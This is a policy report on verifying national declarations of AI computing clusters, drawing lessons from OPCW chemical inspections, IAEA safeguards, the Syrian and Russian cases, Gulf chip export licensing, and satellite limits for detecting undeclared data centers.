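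No member is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. OPCW reports record none for 2017 (OPCW, 2018), 2018, 2023 or 2024. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) suggests that states do not use this right when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser would also be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation because only members can do so, as its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) confirms.

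### What inspectors have found

In 2024 inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 eligible sites, about 4%. They recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance, but they found many smaller faults. In 108 cases they recommended adding information to the declaration. Eleven visits left issues that needed further attention. On three others, inspectors arrived at plants that were not subject to inspection, because the declarations contained mistakes. Negotiators of a compute agreement should therefore expect honest operators to submit some faulty entries, and inspectors would need a quick way to correct them without accusing anyone.

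Some of the faults come from unclear rules. In a paper to members published by the OPCW (2023), China asked for better instructions on matters such as calculating a plant's production capacity, and attributed some discrepancies to differing interpretations. The definitions behind China's own computing totals are also unclear.

Trade records disagree far more often. Members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold in 2023, and the declarations did not match for 567 of them (70%). These cases involved 89 countries, so a few state-led economies cannot account for them. A real diversion would be hard to notice among so many mismatches. Comparing a Chinese list of clusters with foreign suppliers' shipments should work better, because chips are separate items with serial numbers, while chemicals travel in bulk and in mixtures.

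The system also depends on inspectors being able to travel. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, but during the pandemic it carried out only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The budget returns the number to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. Inspectors took samples for analysis at only six of the 200 sites they visited in 2024, and at none in 2021 or 2022. They rely mostly on records, equipment and interviews.

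Whether a state declares on time is a poor guide to whether it declares honestly. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that reported on 2025 by the deadline, including China, Russia and the United States. Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which had reported on time a year earlier, were not on the list. The 25 states that reported late on 2024 included Belgium, which was a day late, and Denmark, which was about two weeks late.

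### How China built its system

China adopted its main regulation on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the treaty took effect and two years before China ratified it, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The regulation covers the production, trade, use, storage, import and export of these chemicals. The State Council issued it, and it applies to both state-owned and private companies, which makes it a precedent for a regulation on AI clusters.

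Several ministries coordinate the policy, and an office in MIIT, the ministry that publishes the computing totals, does the daily work. Provinces have their own agencies for the treaty, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. The authorities also changed how companies file their forecasts, starting with those for 2016, so that local officials could check the forms more easily. Hong Kong and Macau collect their own returns and send them through Beijing.

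China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, but many of them did not concern its chemical industry. Japanese forces left chemical shells in China during the Second World War, and Japan must destroy them under international supervision, which China has every reason to welcome. Of the 429 inspections that China had received by the end of 2015, 100 concerned Japanese weapons, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, an official Chinese report on the treaty. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported the OPCW's 3,000th industry inspection worldwide in August 2015. The other 329 inspections in China would therefore be about a tenth of the industry inspections worldwide, or slightly less, because some of them probably took place at former weapons sites.

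The treaty limits how closely inspectors can watch a country with a large chemical industry. Each year, a state need not accept more inspections of Schedule 3 and other plants than three plus 5% of its declared sites in those classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites. With 1,000 sites it would still receive at most 20 inspections a year, so an average plant could expect one every 50 years. In 2016 China received the maximum of 20, seven at Schedule 3 sites and 13 at other plants.

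The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) shows the effect across regions. Asian members had 59% of the other chemical plants open to inspection but only 47% of the visits planned for 2021, partly because the limit shifted inspections to other countries. The report projects that most members will run out of uninspected plants within a few years, while four or five, which it does not name, will still have many. India is almost certainly one of them, and China is very likely another. India's national authority, NACWC, counted 574 declared plants of this kind in the last year of its series.

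The OPCW keeps its reports on individual sites confidential, so outsiders cannot see how Chinese plants performed. Inspectors visit too few plants a year to support the official Chinese report's claim that the inspections prove China has strictly met its obligations. The inspections do show that Chinese companies submitted declarations and admitted inspectors. Half of the 28 industry inspections in 2016 took place in Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two coastal provinces with many private chemical companies, so China's system has reached well beyond the state-owned conglomerates.

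American officials have more doubts about China's research than about its chemical plants. The State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance because of Chinese work on toxins and on drugs that could serve as incapacitating weapons. Beijing rejects such charges. *China’s Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for reform of the industry inspection system but gives no details, so it is unclear whether China wants fewer inspections or better-chosen ones.

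### Hidden programs in Syria, Libya and Russia

The weapons half of the treaty has had many successes. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. By August 2025 it had carried out 3,518 weapons-related inspections, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. One of the eight states asked for anonymity, and the OPCW's reports still call it "a State Party". A government can therefore make a military declaration to inspectors without publicly admitting it, which might appeal to Beijing for its army's computing clusters.

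Syria shows how badly a military declaration can fail. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a weapons program. A special OPCW team then questioned the declaration for more than a decade. By the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, work on six chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions. The team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The OPCW concluded that the declaration was still neither accurate nor complete.

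The number of amendments to a declaration means little without their content. The United States filed the 83rd update to its weapons declaration in 2023, according to the OPCW (2024), while it was destroying a large old stockpile under inspection. Syria's amendments were suspicious because they revealed whole facilities and came only after inspectors had found gaps.

Even full access to a known site did not settle the doubts. The OPCW had a mandate to inspect every room at two sites of Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre twice a year. In 2018 its inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, Barzah. During the inspectors' eleventh round of visits, in November 2024, Syrian officials still gave no information that would explain it.

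The rest of Syria's chemical weapons program began to come to light only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) quotes the UN official Adedeji Ebo as saying that more than 100 sites besides the declared ones may have been involved in the program. OPCW teams had visited more than 20 places in a year and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification in November. OPCW members had restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons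 watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Many of the 100 sites may turn out to have had no role in the program, but the bombs show that the Assad government's declaration was false.

Libya had followed a similar course. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the treaty in 2004 and declared its mustard gas. After rebels overthrew it in 2011, the new authorities declared further chemical munitions that Gaddafi had kept back.

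Russia's case is more contested. The country finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, and the OPCW verified this. The following March, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an agent from the same family in 2020. British and American officials concluded that Russia had kept an undeclared program, which Moscow denies. The schedules did not list these agents until members added them in 2019, though the general ban already applied. No government requested a challenge inspection despite the accusations, and Russia kept submitting its industry declarations on time.

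The war in Ukraine has added evidence about the use of chemicals, which is separate from their declaration. In 2024, two laboratories working for the OPCW found the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil that Ukraine had collected near the front line. The treaty forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare, but the laboratories' task was to identify the substance, and they did not say who had used it.

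In Syria, Libya and Russia, the hidden or suspected work belonged to the state's weapons establishment. Before the treaty, however, some states used civilian industry as cover. In the 1980s Iraq made nerve agents under the name of a state pesticide company, and Libya built a weapons plant at Rabta that it described as a pharmaceutical factory. These cases are a warning about civil-military fusion, because a government that controls the army and owns the factory can easily label a weapons plant as a civilian one.

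Outsiders learned of these programs from defectors, foreign intelligence, victims of attacks or a change of government, and none came to light through a routine industry inspection. On this evidence, a Chinese declaration of compute would probably be most reliable for large commercial clusters and least reliable for machines owned by the defense conglomerates and the army.

### American delays and exceptions

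The United States ratified the treaty on April 25, 1997, the same day as China, but was much slower to apply it to its chemical industry. More than two years later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) was only a proposal to make companies report and admit inspectors. The first full industry declarations followed in 2000. For about three years, the OPCW inspected chemical plants in other countries but had no access to American ones.

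The cause was Congress, which did not pass an implementing law until October 1998. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis. The treaty contains no such right of refusal, and it lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories abroad so that no state has to trust another's chemists.

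The hardest test of the refusal clause would be a challenge inspection, but no government has requested one in the United States. The clause still gives other governments an excuse to claim the same right to refuse. The treaty forbids reservations to its articles, but Congress achieved much the same effect as a reservation through domestic law. An agreement on compute could face this problem in both countries, from national security exceptions in the United States and secrecy laws in China.

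Other market economies did not need such exceptions. British law requires every company and university that works with certain toxic chemicals to report on request and to admit OPCW inspectors, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The British authority deals with about 350 organizations a year. The American failures were at least easy to see, because the government published its late rules and its exceptions.

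### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN-backed teams with much wider powers uncovered the program, with help from American intelligence and an Iraqi defector.

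In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on research, mines and factories that make sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can take environmental samples elsewhere. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency now compares a state's reports with information collected by IAEA inspectors and with outside sources such as trade data, news and scientific papers. Analysts update a database of these outside sources daily. Krawec considers a public database of this kind the easiest tool to copy for AI, because it needs no government's consent.

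Inspectors also visit nuclear facilities more often than chemical plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or over two per facility. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors and makes one industry visit a year for every 25 eligible sites.

Nuclear inspections in China, however, provide little evidence of whether its declarations are complete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, so Beijing chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a few of them. Military sites are excluded. The United States has a similar arrangement. An agreement on AI compute that exempted each country's military computers would follow the same model.

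Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using measures such as inspectors' access and whether inspections are automatic. Treaties between two states, mostly Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The START I nuclear treaty scored 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Treaties with many members scored lower even when they covered equally dangerous weapons. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but the pattern suggests that China and the United States could agree to closer checks on each other than the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would accept.

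### Chemical plants and computing clusters

The most common objection to this comparison is that AI has more civilian uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has none, while the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The objection holds for Schedule 1 chemicals, but most of the system covers dual-use industry, which inspectors have worked with since 1997. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, presumably nearly all for ordinary manufacturing, and most declared plants make no listed chemicals.

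A more serious difference is that changing a cluster's use leaves less evidence than changing a chemical factory's product. To switch a factory from pesticides to nerve agents, workers need different ingredients, protective equipment and time to clean the pipes, and they may leave residues that a laboratory can find much later. An operator can switch a cluster from one customer to another in minutes, and the chips keep no trace of the earlier work. The only evidence is in logs, saved files, and records of power and network traffic, most of which the operator controls.

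The five days' notice that chemical inspectors give would therefore be much more damaging at a data center, where an operator could use it to end a job and delete its files. But an operator who stopped a run halfway to 10^26 FLOP would still have some 1.5 million chip-days to explain. Inspectors could ask for that explanation only if they had a record of how busy the site had been that the operator could not alter. A tamper-resistant meter or network recorder would provide evidence of past activity at a cluster, as residues do at a chemical plant.

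AI's advantage over the chemical industry is that it has fewer large sites to inspect. An inspectorate as busy as the OPCW's industry section could visit each of China's 52 largest AI facilities almost four times a year, or about twice if it also had to cover a similar number in the United States. Random selection and a limit of 20 visits would be unnecessary. The buildings also can't be moved, although their chips can be taken away by truck.

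Finding qualified inspectors may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Both problems are worse for checking the list of training runs than the list of clusters, since almost any trained technician can count chips.

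The 1987 missile treaty offers a model for monitoring a site that can change use quickly. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because both groups were already there, neither had to give notice before inspecting.

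## Can Gulf governments vouch for the chips in their state-funded data centers?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could probably give a believable count of their advanced AI chips, because the American companies that supply them could confirm or contradict it. Proving who uses the chips would be much harder. A declaration by either country would raise some of the same doubts as one by China, because ruling families control the main AI companies, the state finances the clusters, and neither country has courts or newspapers free to challenge official figures. But both depend on foreign hardware suppliers, and Washington has used that dependence to obtain assurances.

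### Who owns the clusters

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi firm that is the UAE's leading AI company. He is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He chairs MGX as well, a state-backed firm that invests in AI companies and data centers at home and abroad. If the Emirati government declared a cluster and G42 confirmed the figures, both statements would come from people who answer to the same small group.

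In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a consortium led by G42 is building it. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the cluster would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of China's official total for March 2026.

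Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Foreign shareholders would want reliable accounts, which could give outsiders another source to compare with a declaration.

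### Planned, licensed and delivered chips

Most of the published numbers are for planned imports and purchases. Egan (2025) describes in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, a deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Humain said in November 2025 it would buy 600,000. The Commerce Department licensed far fewer on the day of that announcement.

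| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus | More than 6 gigawatts for Humain |
| Chips in the announced deals | 500,000 a year | 600,000 |
| Chips licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Next stage | First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, expected in 2026 | About 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, in phases from late 2026 |

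Like the chip names in SpaceX's prospectus, the license figure could refer to single GPUs or to two-GPU units. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, 35,000 single GPUs would equal about 88,000 H100s, three times the threshold in the reference case. If the license counted two-GPU units, the total would be about 175,000 H100s.

Outsiders know less about deliveries. According to ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade publication, G42 said in January 2026 that it expected its first advanced chips within months. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected before the end of the year. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the figure for Colossus 2's newer cluster, 35,000 GPUs would use only 70 megawatts, so G42 would need more to fill the first phase.

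Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*. The expansion includes a data center in the United States, so analysts can't safely count all 16,000 toward the UAE's total.

War has also made the plans less certain. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Emirati planners want to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country. They have discussed putting some underground and housing the most sensitive military workloads inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

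Such a network would be much harder to declare and check than one campus in the desert. A 20-megawatt site with Colossus 2's hardware would fall just below the reference case's threshold. Fifty such sites could hold a gigawatt of compute without any of them having to be declared, unless the agreement followed Baker and colleagues and counted them as one cluster. Underground sites would still need to release heat, but satellite analysts would have less cooling equipment to measure. Inspectors would be least likely to enter military sites inside mountains.

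### What the governments promised

The first assurances concerned G42's Chinese equipment. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from both countries because of their close ties to Chinese technology companies, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI thaw*. That December, Fortune (2023) reported, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware. G42 removed its Huawei equipment in 2024 as Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

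The May 2025 agreement was more specific about money than about security. The UAE promised to match its domestic projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, but officials were still working out the security measures when Egan wrote in July. The Trump administration had already rescinded Biden's rule limiting chip exports to most countries, which would have imposed strict conditions on the UAE, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

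Washington then expanded access in stages. In October 2025 it approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42, still waiting for approval, said it had "gold-standard" protections against diversion to China. Washington approved the licenses for G42 and Humain in November.

Those licenses are not public, so outsiders know their terms mainly from officials and the companies. G42 puts its American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a technology and compliance framework that, according to Inc. Arabia, G42 built and the US government approved. In February 2026, G42 added monitoring built to American specifications in its own data centers, according to The Next Web.

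Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department tied continued access to "demonstrable security compliance" after a meeting in March 2026. The article also reports that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a single information display shared by several parties. If the display showed the number, location and activity of the chips, it would resemble a live declaration, but one made to a single foreign government.

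The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, checks compliance. It has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities. American suppliers and operators provide a second check, since they must obey American law wherever they work. If a buyer broke its terms, BIS could revoke the license and Washington could stop future shipments. The UAE would therefore risk losing 500,000 chips a year if it diverted some of the 35,000. But this threat will weaken as more chips are installed, because an export ban cannot remove chips that have already arrived.

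### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed much of this system for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a license. The exemption also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It excludes other state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors. MGX still needs licenses, but BIS intends to review applications involving it favorably.

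G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by then or apply again. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) cite reports that Emirati officials promised G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. American owners would be subject to American courts, which would make G42's figures more credible. A change in G42's ownership would not affect the Emirati government's own clusters.

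The law firm Squire Patton Boggs cautions against calling the new arrangement license-free, since companies qualify only if BIS approves them by name. Leber and colleagues are more worried because the earlier security conditions, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access, were part of the licenses and ended with them. They also think the US government now has less visibility into Emirati data centers. Exporters have to say who will use the chips when they apply for a license, and BIS expects the rule to cut applications by about 50 a year across all kinds of goods.

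G42 responded to the rule by promising to maintain "rigorous safeguards", but Leber and colleagues found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return for the upgrade. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, so Humain still needs licenses. Its chips may now be under closer American supervision than G42's.

Some of the terms are official and others come only from press reports or the companies:

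| Term | Status | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 need no license until April 6, 2027 | Published rule | Whether they will become American companies in time |
| Other state-owned companies need approval | Published rule | Which companies have applied |
| The UAE matches its investment in the United States | Published summary | The amounts and dates |
| Chip access requires "demonstrable security compliance" | State Department statement, reported in the press | The test for compliance |
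| G42 has monitoring to American specifications | Press report | What it records and who sees the data |
| American investors take a majority of G42 | Press reports | The buyers and their powers |

CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* calls for formal governance and oversight of the Gulf deals. Third countries would also find a formal arrangement easier to assess than a set of private licenses and press statements.

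### Chinese customers and remote access

Chips in a Gulf data center could help a Chinese developer if someone shipped them to China or if a Chinese company rented them where they are. An inspector with access to the site could detect shipping much more easily than renting.

A cluster at the reference case's threshold would need about 11,600 GB300 GPUs, a third of the chips at a site with 35,000. If someone removed that many, an inspector who asked to see 12 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If a Chinese company instead rented 11,600 of the chips for 100 days, every one would still be in its rack. To detect the rental, the inspector would need customer records and would have to know who really owned each customer.

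Two American rules from 2026 address such customers. The first took effect on January 15 and mainly concerns sales to China. It lets BIS consider exports of chips no faster than Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an exporter must provide, among other things, the buyer's procedures for screening its customers and a list of remote users in eight jurisdictions, including China, Russia and Iran, with those users' owners and intermediaries.

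This rule has little direct effect on the Gulf's largest purchases, because GB300s are faster than the limit. It is a useful model of what a host could declare about its customers. The entries in the reference case include a cluster's owner and operator, but a rented cluster would also need a list like this one.

The second rule, in force since November 19, is directly relevant to Gulf hosts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule appears to restore some of the protection that Leber and colleagues said the July rule had removed. G42's special status probably does not exempt the company, because the July rule kept the licensing requirements based on who uses the chips and how.

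BIS still has to learn who the customers are. It can demand records from an American operator such as Oracle and prosecute employees who falsify them. When G42 runs a cluster for its own customers, BIS depends much more on G42's cooperation and on whatever the monitoring equipment records.

Congress may add a check that depends less on the host government. According to Hancock, lawmakers are trying to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would help detect smuggled chips but would not reveal remote users.

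### Doubts and safeguards

The doubts about G42's independence are as serious as those about any Chinese company. Its chairman runs the UAE's national security, its employees have no free press to turn to, and the government could order it to withhold information. Its past dealings with Huawei also show a willingness to work closely with Chinese suppliers, although American rules were looser then.

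The Americans who check the assurances have interests of their own. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* alleges that Emirati officials and entities invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. According to the report, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42, backed the deal. ServerNews, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, says that the investors were to receive 49% of the company and that Trump reported $263 million from selling a stake in it. MGX later used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

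The Democrats count at least ten policy decisions that have since benefited the UAE. Their report is partisan, and its timeline does not prove that the money caused the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support in the war with Iran as a reason for easing controls, and the Biden administration had already made the country a Major Defense Partner in 2024. Still, American officials who found chips missing would be reporting on their president's former business partners and on a country that has promised $1.4 trillion in investment, and Nvidia would be reporting on a customer.

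The safeguards rest mostly on the Gulf states' interests. They want many more chips than they have, and G42 hopes to sell AI services abroad, which would be difficult if foreign customers or Washington stopped trusting it. American companies also operate some of the most important sites. Their staff would notice missing racks and could go to American courts or reporters without the Emirati government's permission.

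Gulf governments have some alternatives to the United States. ServerNews reports that Huawei has tried to sell AI chips to the UAE, and ECFR reports that Chinese companies offered AI platforms to the Gulf with few conditions after the 2023 restrictions. MGX is also investing in a data center near Paris that will serve the French AI company Mistral. For now, these alternatives are probably too small to replace American supply, but they give both governments something to bargain with.

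On balance, a Gulf declaration would be most reliable for clusters that American companies operate. At G42's and Humain's own sites, it would be fairly reliable about the number of chips but much less reliable about who the customers are. It would be least reliable for the Emirati armed forces' machines, which no longer need a license and are not necessarily run by an American company.

American officials do not appear to have publicly confirmed that any chips licensed to G42 or Humain were diverted to China. This is mildly reassuring, but there has been little time for many of the chips to be diverted, and BIS does not publish the results of its checks at these sites. The UAE is also a busy trading hub, and the July rule mentions illicit procurement networks that try to exploit it. If chips passed through a small trading company in Dubai, that would be little evidence of whether G42 keeps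 its promises.

### What Beijing would make of the assurances

The assurances were designed to satisfy Washington, and Beijing would have less reason to trust them because the suppliers, the inspecting officials and many of the operators are American. In July 2026 the UAE and US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi to speed up military uses of AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Chinese analysts could reasonably suspect that some Emirati clusters serve the American military.

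A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would also leave these clusters off both countries' lists, like the rented site in Malaysia described earlier. Washington could close much of this gap by declaring every overseas site that an American company operates. But Beijing could not check the sites that G42 runs for itself unless the UAE joined the agreement or accepted inspectors under a separate one.

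### Why the Gulf is a poor guide to China

The Gulf experience shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about a state-directed economy when a foreign supplier sets the terms. G42 removed equipment, accepted monitoring and discussed selling a controlling stake because it could not get the best chips otherwise. Its ruler-controlled ownership did not prevent this. The visibility depended on Washington's interest in it, and it shrank in July when the supplier began asking for less.

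No foreign government has comparable leverage over Chinese-made chips, and Beijing's draft plan for its national computing network would require mostly domestic technology. American records could still help with the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, but those chips will make up a shrinking share of the total.

If the Gulf states began to fill their data centers with Huawei chips, the supplier's records would be in China, and Washington would have to rely on Beijing to confirm an Emirati or Saudi chip count.

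## How large an undeclared cluster could go unnoticed?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders would probably notice a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if its owner had made no effort to hide it, but that nobody can rule out a cluster of up to about 100,000 that a government has hidden. The reference case's threshold of about 29,000 lies between these estimates. The evidence for both estimates is thin.

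### What satellites can find

The estimate of 10,000 comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to identify data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt limit is approximate because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a program that recognized half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained, but if there were 20, a perfect score would still be compatible with missing up to 14% of such sites. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure depends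 on this single analysis and assumes that nobody tried to hide the building.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country the size of China. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centers. If it made that mistake with one building in a thousand, a search of a million factories and warehouses would produce a thousand false leads. Epoch AI avoids this problem by starting from news reports and documents, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases.

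Larger clusters are harder to hide because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller clusters use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

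| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Visible difference from other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Clear, for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | Slight |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units, as at many shops | None |

Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so 10 megawatts of computing equipment like that at Horinger would provide only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A Huawei cluster at the reference case's threshold would draw six times Clymer's limit. Satellite analysts who looked in the right place should recognize it unless someone had disguised it.

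Other sensors are better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Seismic sensors must be close to the site and, according to Scher and Thiergart, may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Intercepted communications would reveal little about a training run, because the heavy traffic between the chips stays inside the building.

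Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible, though they say they have not investigated concealment enough and that the range of what is possible is very uncertain. Baker and colleagues also expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find using images and public sources. They suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centers, since a large site needs many specialized components besides its chips. They would also have inspectors check declared data centers for hidden rooms, because an undeclared cluster could share a building with a declared one.

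### What a hidden cluster could train

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of its peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days. In the reference case, the smaller cluster's run would have to be listed, but the cluster itself would not. An agreement's list of clusters could therefore be accurate even if a run that took most of a year went unnoticed.

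Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, one with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 380 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.8 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

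Satellites help enforce the first two limits but do little to enforce the others. Developers are also increasingly able to split a training run across several smaller sites, so inspectors need to find smaller clusters.

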